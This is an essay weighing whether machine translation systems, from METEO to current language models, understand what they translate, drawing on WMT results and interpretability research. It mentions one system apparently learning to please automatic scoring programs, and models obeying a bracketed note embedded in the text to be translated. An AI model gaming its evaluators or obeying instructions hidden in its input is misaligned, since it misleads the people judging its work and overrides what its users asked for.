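The result of a Turing test depends partly on how easily the judges are fooled. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 30 percent of judges that it was human, which increased interest in alternative tests, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the website of a rival test. Van Duijn and colleagues say current language models can pass the Turing test, but people still dispute whether the models understand anything.

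The rival test uses Winograd schemas. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) defines a schema as a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain an ambiguous reference whose meaning changes with those words. The name comes from an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, reproduced on a web page of the same title by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" presumably means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared".

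A program that takes the Winograd Schema Challenge has to choose an answer, so it can't change the subject as a chatbot can when a judge asks something difficult. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, add that the questions should be easy for people and require no special training. Language models have since solved most of the published schemas, though their training text may have included some of them with the answers.

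Winograd's example tests understanding, but it is a weak test of translation into French. The French words for the councilmen and the demonstrators are both masculine plural, so "they" becomes "ils" in either sentence, and a program can translate both correctly without working out who feared or advocated violence. The words for the trophy and the suitcase differ in gender in French, so to choose the pronoun reliably, a program has to work out which one "it" refers to. How much a program must work out therefore depends partly on the grammar of the target language.

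In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form, such as the marks on a page, cannot understand language however well it performs. They wrote that such a system has "a priori no way to learn meaning", which connects form with what a speaker intends to communicate.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult or asks for help against a bear, it cannot reply sensibly because it has never encountered coconuts, catapults or bears.

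Whether the octopus argument succeeds depends on how one defines understanding. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts it if meaning is a relation between language and something outside language, but not under every common definition. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) contends that text is obviously enough for knowledge of a language's structure but not for acting in the world. It also argues that the octopus is implausible, because a creature that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) warns that the octopus story would have severe drawbacks as an actual test, similar to those of the Turing test.

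Van Duijn and colleagues report two further replies. Some researchers hold that the meaning of a term like "justice" or "prime number" lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a system could learn from text. Others point out that people can refer to a long-dead mathematician because their community has kept using the name. Language models may similarly inherit the reference of words from that community. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, arguing that statistical patterns in text can themselves encode an implicit form of grounding. In a 2022 survey, about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

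The octopus would have an easier job as a translator. Suppose one islander writes in French, the other reads English, and the octopus has learned to translate between them from many translated messages. When the French speaker asks how to fight off a bear, the octopus only has to pass the question on in English to someone who knows what a bear is, and can do so without knowing the answer. Its lack of understanding would cause problems mainly when a message was ambiguous, for instance if a French word could mean either rope or string and only one of them would work in a catapult.

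### Where the two kinds of test differ

| | Test of usefulness | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | The output and what a reader can do with it | The system |
| Purpose | The result applies to particular readers and tasks | The result should not depend on what anyone wants from the system |
| Degrees | More or less useful | More or less on most accounts, but none at all for a computer, according to Searle |
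| Cases | Mostly typical texts | Often rare, altered or unfamiliar ones |
| Right answer for the wrong reason | Success | Failure |

An example in Ó Muireartaigh's *Gushing Prose* (2023) shows how the verdict on a translation depends on what one judges. He typed "bowl" into a translation program, meaning the way a cricketer delivers a ball, and got the Japanese word for the dish. He says the machine made no mistake, because it did what he asked and his question was wrong. That may be a fair description of the machine, but the translation is useless to a reader who wants to know about cricket, regardless of who is at fault.

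Searle accepted that understanding has degrees. He understood French stories less well than English ones, and German stories less well still. But he held that a computer's understanding was "zero". That verdict doesn't help a user compare two translation programs, because it is the same for both. A user with a contract to translate needs to know which program will make fewer harmful errors.

The same system can do well or badly depending on which sentences are tested. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 sentences in a company's manuals are routine and 10 are unusual, and a program translates all the routine sentences correctly and none of the unusual ones. It scores 99 percent on a representative sample and zero on a test of only unusual sentences. Both scores are correct, but the company should care mostly about the first unless the unusual sentences are the safety warnings.

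People who test for understanding prefer unfamiliar cases because a system may have memorized the familiar ones. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Someone who sees only the label will expect chocolate. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, got this right, but often failed to account for the change when the researcher Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. This suggested that the model had learned the standard puzzle rather than how people form beliefs. But later researchers found that models made many fewer such errors when told explicitly what transparency implied. The failures may therefore have shown ignorance about transparent bags more than about beliefs, which means that a failed test of understanding can be as hard to interpret as a passed one.

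The statistical program correctly chose "parc" for "pen" in "The box was in the pen", but only because "parc" so often follows "dans le". The translation is just as useful to a reader who wants to find the toy box, but someone testing the program's understanding should count it as a failure.

Wilks made a related point about researchers who took working programs as proof of their theories. He had long conjectured that any theory, "no matter how bizarre", would work for some machine translation. A program's success is therefore weak evidence that its designers were right about language.

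Why a system gets an answer right also matters to users who will rely on it for new kinds of text. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden sentence was probable, but only 13 percent when it was improbable. A translation system with the same weakness would do well on ordinary letters but might mistranslate one with unexpected content. Newer models that reason before answering do much better on such ciphers, but the probability of the answer still affects them. Tests of usefulness should therefore also include unfamiliar cases, in proportion to how often users will meet them and how much harm an error would do.

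### Useful without understanding, and the reverse

METEO, the program that translated Canadian weather forecasts, was useful for decades but did not understand them by any account of understanding. It could translate "rain changing to snow" into French, but it could not infer from the forecast that someone going out might need an umbrella. It used no model of the weather and had no sensors, and nobody has suggested that it was conscious.

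A translator can understand a text and still fail a test of usefulness. Suppose a Canadian company receives a 40-page call for bids in Portuguese on Monday, and bids are due on Friday. One of its engineers grew up in Lisbon and understands every page, but she can translate only five pages a day, so she would need eight working days and miss the deadline. A rough machine translation on Monday afternoon would at least let the company decide whether to bid.

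She may also make mistakes in English. The Portuguese word "eventualmente" means "possibly", but it looks like "eventually". If she writes that the contractor "will eventually pay" for repairs, her colleagues will think the payment is certain, when in the original it is only possible. She would have understood the sentence and still mistranslated it. She could, however, answer questions about the document in conversation, which would make her understanding useful in another way.

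In 1971 Bar-Hillel suggested asking human translators to ignore the circumstances in which a text was produced, then finding out how satisfied various users were with the result. A translator did something similar in an experiment when he worked on Matsuzaki and colleagues' dialogues in random order. He understood each English sentence, but his translations served the pupils well only when he could see the whole dialogue, because he also needed to know what the speakers were talking about.

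### Would success on any text show understanding?

METEO succeeded because weather forecasts are so uniform. It is harder to explain how a program without understanding could translate any kind of text, from contracts to jokes. Melby, in *Machine Translation and Philosophy of Language* (1994), described a developer whose Dutch–English system produced usable translations in its own subject and gibberish when he tried it on a newspaper. Melby predicted that nobody would ever extend the techniques of the time to general language. Those techniques relied on a short list of fixed meanings for each word, but people constantly invent new meanings that make sense afterward and that nobody could have listed in advance. The ancestor of "treacle", for example, was a Greek word for a wild animal. It came to mean an animal's bite, then an injury, then a medicine for injuries, then the sweetener in the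 medicine, and finally molasses.

Melby left open the possibility that machines could manage general language, but said they would need entirely new techniques. Neural networks fit that description fairly well, since they adjust the representation of each word to its context instead of choosing from a list.

The simplest way to succeed without understanding would be to store a translation of every possible sentence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if only one string in 10³⁰ made sense, that would leave 10⁵⁰ sentences to store. A program that translates new sentences reliably must therefore use a much more compact method. On unrestricted text, it must also make many of the distinctions that a reader makes, such as telling ink apart from a box or an inkstand.

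What success on all kinds of text would prove again depends on the account of understanding. If understanding is an ability, such success would show a good deal of it, though not all of it. A translator can leave "they" ambiguous in French, but someone explaining the sentence has to decide what the word refers to. Wilks could not imagine purely statistical programs answering questions or summarizing texts, but language models now do both. These abilities are better evidence of understanding in Bar-Hillel's sense than translation alone.

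Success is weaker evidence of a coherent internal model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it was full of impossible streets and flyovers, and the models did very badly after unusual but valid detours. Testing on a large sample of ordinary rides had not revealed the problem. In translation, too, a high score on ordinary text does not show that a system can translate every text. If a system also handled all unusual but valid text, its success would be much harder to explain without a coherent model.

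On the other two accounts, which are Searle's and the view that words need grounding in perception, no number of good translations would show that a machine understands. Bar-Hillel wrote in 1971 that high-quality machine translation was possible only if the machine had understood the text "in an appropriate sense". His claim is compatible with Searle's view, though it sounds like the opposite. Bar-Hillel's standard for understanding is being able to tell what the author meant to state, ask or command. The Chinese Room as a whole meets that standard, because it would answer questions about the author's intentions as well as a native speaker would. Searle would agree that it gives the right answers but deny that it understands them.

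The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of the many defenders of the systems reply, took a position between them. He wrote of "competence without comprehension". Computers do arithmetic without knowing what a number is, and evolution produced eyes although nothing in the process understood optics. METEO fits the phrase. But Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of competences. On his view, a system that could translate, explain, summarize and answer questions about any text would have much of what comprehension consists of. Searle would say it still lacked something essential, and no further test of its behavior could settle the disagreement.

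The sociologist Elena Esposito questions whether machines should be compared with people at all, and considers it shortsighted to value them only for how well they imitate people. Xu, Olteanu and Campbell (2025), in *Dumb intelligence?*, cite her view that recent progress in AI came once developers stopped trying to make computers work as the human mind does. They also develop her view that a machine does not need intelligence to communicate with people. They treat all translation as mediation by technology, and point out that a computer's output makes sense to its user in a very different way than it does to the machine.

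This is a good description of the Oak Ridge physicists, who learned about Russian experiments through a program with no knowledge of physics. But Xu and colleagues define translation so broadly that it includes the emergence of living organisms from inanimate matter. Their definition unsurprisingly includes some translation without understanding, but it doesn't help anyone decide which programs to trust with a contract. Communication through a machine can also fail, as when a doctor writes that a patient should stop taking a medicine and the patient reads that she should keep taking it. To avoid this, the program has to preserve the doctor's instruction, but it doesn't need to have thoughts about medicine.

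## Whether today's translation systems understand what they translate

Large language models are a harder case than METEO. They translate far better than programs of its generation, and researchers can now examine some of what happens inside them as they process a text.

### How well current systems translate

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Research teams submitted 36, and the organizers collected translations from the other 24, which were language models and online services.

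The organizers thought earlier tests had become too easy. They had a program estimate how hard each news article, social media thread and speech transcript would be to translate, and kept the hardest. For English news they used only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events. They also preferred recent texts, which were less likely to be in the systems' training data.

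The systems received whole documents. For most languages, bilingual annotators then marked each error as minor or major and gave every passage a score from 0 to 100. For 15 of the 16 language pairs that people judged, the annotators also scored translations by professionals. The table gives some of the results.

| Languages | Professional translator | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
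| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Different people judged each language, so the scores are comparable only within a row. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equaled or beat the professional translation in 10 of the 15 language pairs. The professional translation was in the top group of statistically similar results in six pairs, and was the only translation in that group in five: from English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and from Japanese into Chinese.

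Bar-Hillel's standard for high quality was the work of an average qualified translator, mistakes included. By that standard, fully automatic high-quality translation now exists for several language pairs, at least for texts like these.

These results call for some caution because the professional translations were ordinary commissioned work, without the extra checking that a sworn or published translation gets. In addition, only one person judged the translations from Czech into German, and the 39 people who judged the Chinese translations agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23, where 1 would be full agreement.

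A researcher with translation experience rechecked part of the Serbian results and found that the annotators had marked correct passages as errors and overlooked words that don't exist. In the official evaluation of 40 documents, 19.2 percent of the words in the human translation fell within marked errors. The researcher's count was 7.8 percent, still higher than Gemini's 5.8 percent, though the human translation had slightly more exceptionally idiomatic passages.

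Judges can also miss the kinds of errors that a lack of understanding would cause. Zouhar and colleagues collected sentences that the leading systems translate badly, and asked 22 bilingual people to rate translations of 317 of them. The raters first gave the human translations an average of 81 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77. After they saw rules describing what each sentence was meant to test, the averages changed to 91 and 68. The rules may have pushed some raters toward the views of the people who contributed the sentences about what mattered, although the raters were free to disagree. Still, the gap grew from 4 points to 23, which suggests that the annotators at WMT also overlooked some errors. The effect there was probably smaller, because the WMT texts were not chosen to cause such errors.

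Programs that score translations are even less reliable. They ranked a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one of the language pairs at WMT, but people ranked it considerably lower. Its developers had used similar scoring programs to train it, so it may have learned partly to produce translations that they score highly.

The systems' translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, were largely unusable. The systems often produced Swahili instead, which many Maasai people speak but which belongs to a different language family. The scores do not show which translation was better, because the annotators hardly agreed with one another and scored even the human version below 10. When translating into Egyptian Arabic, the systems tended to write the standard Arabic of books and newspapers. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced several more small languages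 for the 2026 round, including Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi.

### Looking for concepts inside a network

A language model translates the same way it does everything else, by predicting the next word. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that receives "translate to French sea otter" and continues with "loutre de mer". No table could hold all the word sequences that a language allows, so a neural network must store what it has learned in a more compact form. It is therefore more than a version of IBM's system with more text and counts of longer word sequences.

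To find out what that form is, researchers look for *features*. At each layer, the network represents a word as a list of numbers, and a feature is a direction in the space of such lists that corresponds to something in the text, such as a particular person or place. Because a network represents far more features than it has numbers in a list, the features overlap, and nobody can read them off directly. Researchers separate them by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum:

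x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *x* is the list for one word, each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *f* measures how active that feature is. There may be millions of directions, but training keeps nearly all the *f*'s at zero for any one word. Researchers then collect the texts that make a given *f* large and name the feature after what those texts have in common.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It activated when a text named or described the bridge, in several languages, and when the model received a picture of it. Other bridges and San Francisco sights activated it only weakly. Another feature, for transit infrastructure, responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

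A feature that responds to both English and Japanese descriptions of the bridge is shared across languages. IBM's tables, by contrast, linked "hear" directly to "bravo", with no separate item for what both words expressed. A shared feature is closer to the interlingual design, except that nobody wrote it by hand. It developed during training because it helps predict text in every language that mentions the bridge.

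A feature might respond to the bridge without affecting what the model writes. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the feature and watch the output, which they call steering. They replace the feature's activity *f* with a chosen value *c*, which adds (*c* − *f*)*d* to the list of numbers, and let the network continue. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet normally said it had none. When the researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables.

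Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is one of the causes of the model's output. That is right, but the experiment set the feature to ten times its maximum, which is far outside normal operation. The experiment shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but it is weaker evidence about how much the feature contributes to an ordinary sentence.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied a task closer to translation, tracing how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including ones for smallness and for opposites, while others determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for one language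 with those for another, the model answered in the second language. They also found that this model shared a larger proportion of its features across languages than a smaller model did.

These experiments separate what a word means from the language it is in, as a translator has to. But finding an opposite is a much simpler task than translating a document. A direct test could use Bar-Hillel's sentence "The inkstand was in the pen." Researchers would look for a feature that is active for playpens and other enclosures, switch it off, and have the model translate the sentence into French. If "parc" changed to "stylo" and the rest of the sentence stayed the same, that would show the feature had helped produce the correct translation.

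### Three kinds of understanding

Philosophers have often described understanding as grasping how things are connected. Beckmann and Queloz start from this idea and distinguish three kinds of understanding, each tied to something researchers could look for inside a network.

| Kind of understanding | What to look for in the network |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature that connects the many ways of describing or showing a thing |
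| State of the world | Links between features that record facts and change when the facts change |
| Principled | A compact mechanism that does the work of many memorized facts |

Translation gives the best evidence for conceptual understanding. A system that translates between many languages has to connect many expressions for the same thing, as the features for the bridge and for smallness do. Beckmann and Queloz add that a feature represents something only if it helps cause the model's behavior and its role explains why the model succeeds. Steering has shown that some features help cause the model's behavior. Showing that their role explains its success requires an experiment on correct translations, like the one with the inkstand.

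Understanding the state of the world means, for example, connecting the concept of Michael Jordan with that of a basketball player, rather than storing a probable string of words. In translation, the facts to be connected often come from the text itself. GPT-4o did well when a French pronoun depended on the previous sentence, which suggests that it kept track of what the pronoun referred to. The systems that translated the two nurses as women, although they held a men's record, failed to update one fact based on another. We cannot tell from their output whether they lacked a link between the record and the nurses' gender or had one and did not use it.

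Principled understanding is the hardest kind to establish from translations. When an inkstand is in the pen, a system may translate "pen" as "parc" (playpen) because it has a general mechanism for comparing sizes, or because it has stored the fact that inkstands are bigger than writing pens. A test could use an invented object: "A glorp is two meters long. The glorp was in the pen." If the system chooses "parc" for this sentence and "stylo" (writing pen) when the glorp is two millimeters long, it cannot be relying on a memorized size for glorps.

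Beckmann and Queloz offer some reason to think that training can produce general mechanisms. A researcher accidentally left a network training during a vacation, and the network, which had seemed only to memorize its examples, began to solve new ones. Researchers call this change "grokking". Networks usually become simpler inside as it happens, as if a short rule had replaced a long list. Researchers first observed grokking in small networks that learned arithmetic, so it shows that training can produce such a change, but not that it has done so in a translation system.

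### Signs of surface patterns

The same models also use much cruder methods. Beckmann and Queloz cite research in which language models reproduced passages of their training text word for word, relied on counts of short word sequences, or took shortcuts based on loose correlations. They think a single model uses such methods alongside more sophisticated ones, so it makes more sense to ask which mechanism it uses for a particular task than whether it understands in general.

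In Russian and Serbian, some verb forms and adjectives show whether the writer is a man or a woman, which the English "I" does not. One of the special tests at WMT in 2025 used 1,000 Amazon reviews to find out which gender systems choose when they translate into these languages. Most preferred the masculine. Some chose masculine and feminine about equally often overall, but even these favored the masculine for some kinds of product and the feminine for others. A human translator who knew nothing about the reviewer would also have to guess, and might well guess from the product. The result is therefore good evidence that the systems follow stereotypes in their training text, but it does little to show that they understand less than a person does.

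Another test contained 465 English-to-Russian problems like those in university translation courses. The best systems did better than before on problems that call for rephrasing, but they still carried over English word order and translated fixed phrases literally. The testers compared the systems with beginners, but a student who writes stiff, literal Russian has usually understood the English. Unidiomatic output may show only that a system is bad at putting a meaning into words.

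Some examples in Zouhar and colleagues' collection are harder to excuse. "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" is Italian for "How do you say 'formaggio' in English?" Most systems also translated "formaggio", producing "How do you say cheese in English?" Every word is correct, but the question now contains its own answer. A person who thought for a moment about why someone would ask this would leave "formaggio" in Italian.

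Other errors came from how a word looked. A Hausa sentence about torrential rain used the word "marka-marka" ("torrentially"), and Google Translate produced "This monsoon is marked." A Czech sentence began with "Frnk", which imitates the sound of something whooshing away, and Google's Gemma 4 changed it to "Frank". At WMT, researchers tried informal spellings such as "mooooorreeee" for "more", and some systems copied them into the translation.

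Translations from rare languages can be almost entirely invented. One system was given a question meaning "What's your name?" in Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, and translated it into Arabic as "Have you seen the rabbit?" Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that it could not translate the sentence and recommended asking a linguist. The refusal is much more useful because it gives the reader no false translation to act on.

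The systems are also bad at recognizing such errors in finished translations. Zouhar and colleagues had six language models that had not seen the rules grade translations, and on average all six rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's work above the human translations. The models judged far better once they had the rules. WMT's organizers seem to have found a similar difficulty with technical terms in 2026, since the program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists their findings as "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

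Such hand-picked examples show that a system can match a professional translator without understanding texts as reliably as one. They do not show that the systems work only by surface patterns, since a few sentences of this kind mislead people too.

### What this does to the argument from usefulness

Some people who accept all this evidence will say that language models prove that even expert translation needs no understanding. The best case for this starts with training. Developers train a network to predict words, and the network never sees a cheese or wants to know what one is called. The resulting system outscores a professional translator into Russian but also produces an English sentence asking how to say "cheese" in English. If expert quality required understanding, it is hard to see how a system with such gaps could have reached it.

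If this is right, the argument from usefulness becomes much stronger. Its defenders would no longer have to rely on weather forecasts and patient physicists, because translation without understanding matches an ordinary professional's for some languages and kinds of text. They still would not have shown that it can serve every purpose as well as an expert, since the professionals remained ahead in Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese.

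The weak point is the assumption that the systems understand nothing. A foolish mistake does not establish this, since a person who makes one may have understood everything else. Supporting the assumption would require explaining the good translations by surface patterns alone, and the features shared across languages make such an explanation less plausible. The alternative is to adopt an account like Searle's, on which no program understands anything merely by running. No discovery about features could then refute the assumption, but it would not help explain why language models translate so much better than IBM's program did.

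The opposite view is that today's systems translate better than older ones because they have learned a form of understanding. Older systems failed most clearly where Bar-Hillel said they would, on words and pronouns whose meaning depends on the situation, and language models handle these far better. A plausible reason is that the models have features that represent things regardless of the language, which would help them in the same way that knowing what an inkstand is helps an interpreter more than having only a dictionary.

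But over the same period, developers also used far more text and computing power, and gave the systems whole documents instead of single sentences. These changes may have produced both better translation and richer features, without one causing the other. Researchers could test this by switching off particular features and measuring how much worse the translations become. So far the causal evidence comes from questions about bridges and opposites, not from translation.

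If understanding does explain the improvement, defenders of the modest claim that translation without understanding is useful for some purposes can still cite METEO, but not language models. They would also have to admit that understanding makes a practical difference, since systems that understand more translate better. Readers could still judge a translation by what it is good for, but developers who wanted to improve a system would have a reason to care about what it understands.

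Popescu-Belis allows that language models may understand language in their own way, but he points out that they develop very differently from children. Children hear at most a few thousand words a day in their first years and learn by constantly interacting with other speakers. The largest models train on as much text as the largest public libraries hold, mainly by completing it, and have no senses or limbs for learning about the physical world. They also have nothing that corresponds to the brain's specialized language areas. He does see some similarities between models and brains. Both store what they have learned in the strength of connections, and both keep working fairly well when some of those connections change.

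Beckmann and Queloz reach a related conclusion by examining how language models work internally. They think the models have the internal organization that some kinds of understanding need but, unlike people, run many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. This would explain why the models' errors are so strange. In one of Zouhar and colleagues' examples, the task was to translate an English text into French, but the text began with a bracketed note stating that the target language should be Japanese. Most language models followed the note and translated the rest into Japanese. Google Translate, which did far worse on the collection as a whole, translated both parts into French. A model has to pick up some of the note's meaning to follow it, yet a human translator would be unlikely to make this mistake.

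This view fits the evidence better than the other two, provided that understanding consists of abilities or an internal model. It accounts for both the shared features and the failures with "marka-marka" and the rabbit. It is also the least precise of the three, because almost any mixture of successes and failures would be compatible with a system understanding in its own way. To make the view testable, researchers would have to predict from a model's mechanisms which texts it will mistranslate.

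An unfamiliar kind of understanding makes it harder for users to predict what a system will translate well. A human translator who handles a difficult opinion column with ease can almost certainly translate a simple question in the same language, but a language model may manage the column and then fail on the question about cheese. Somebody who wants to rely on a model for hospital leaflets therefore needs to test it on such leaflets, even if it does well on harder texts.
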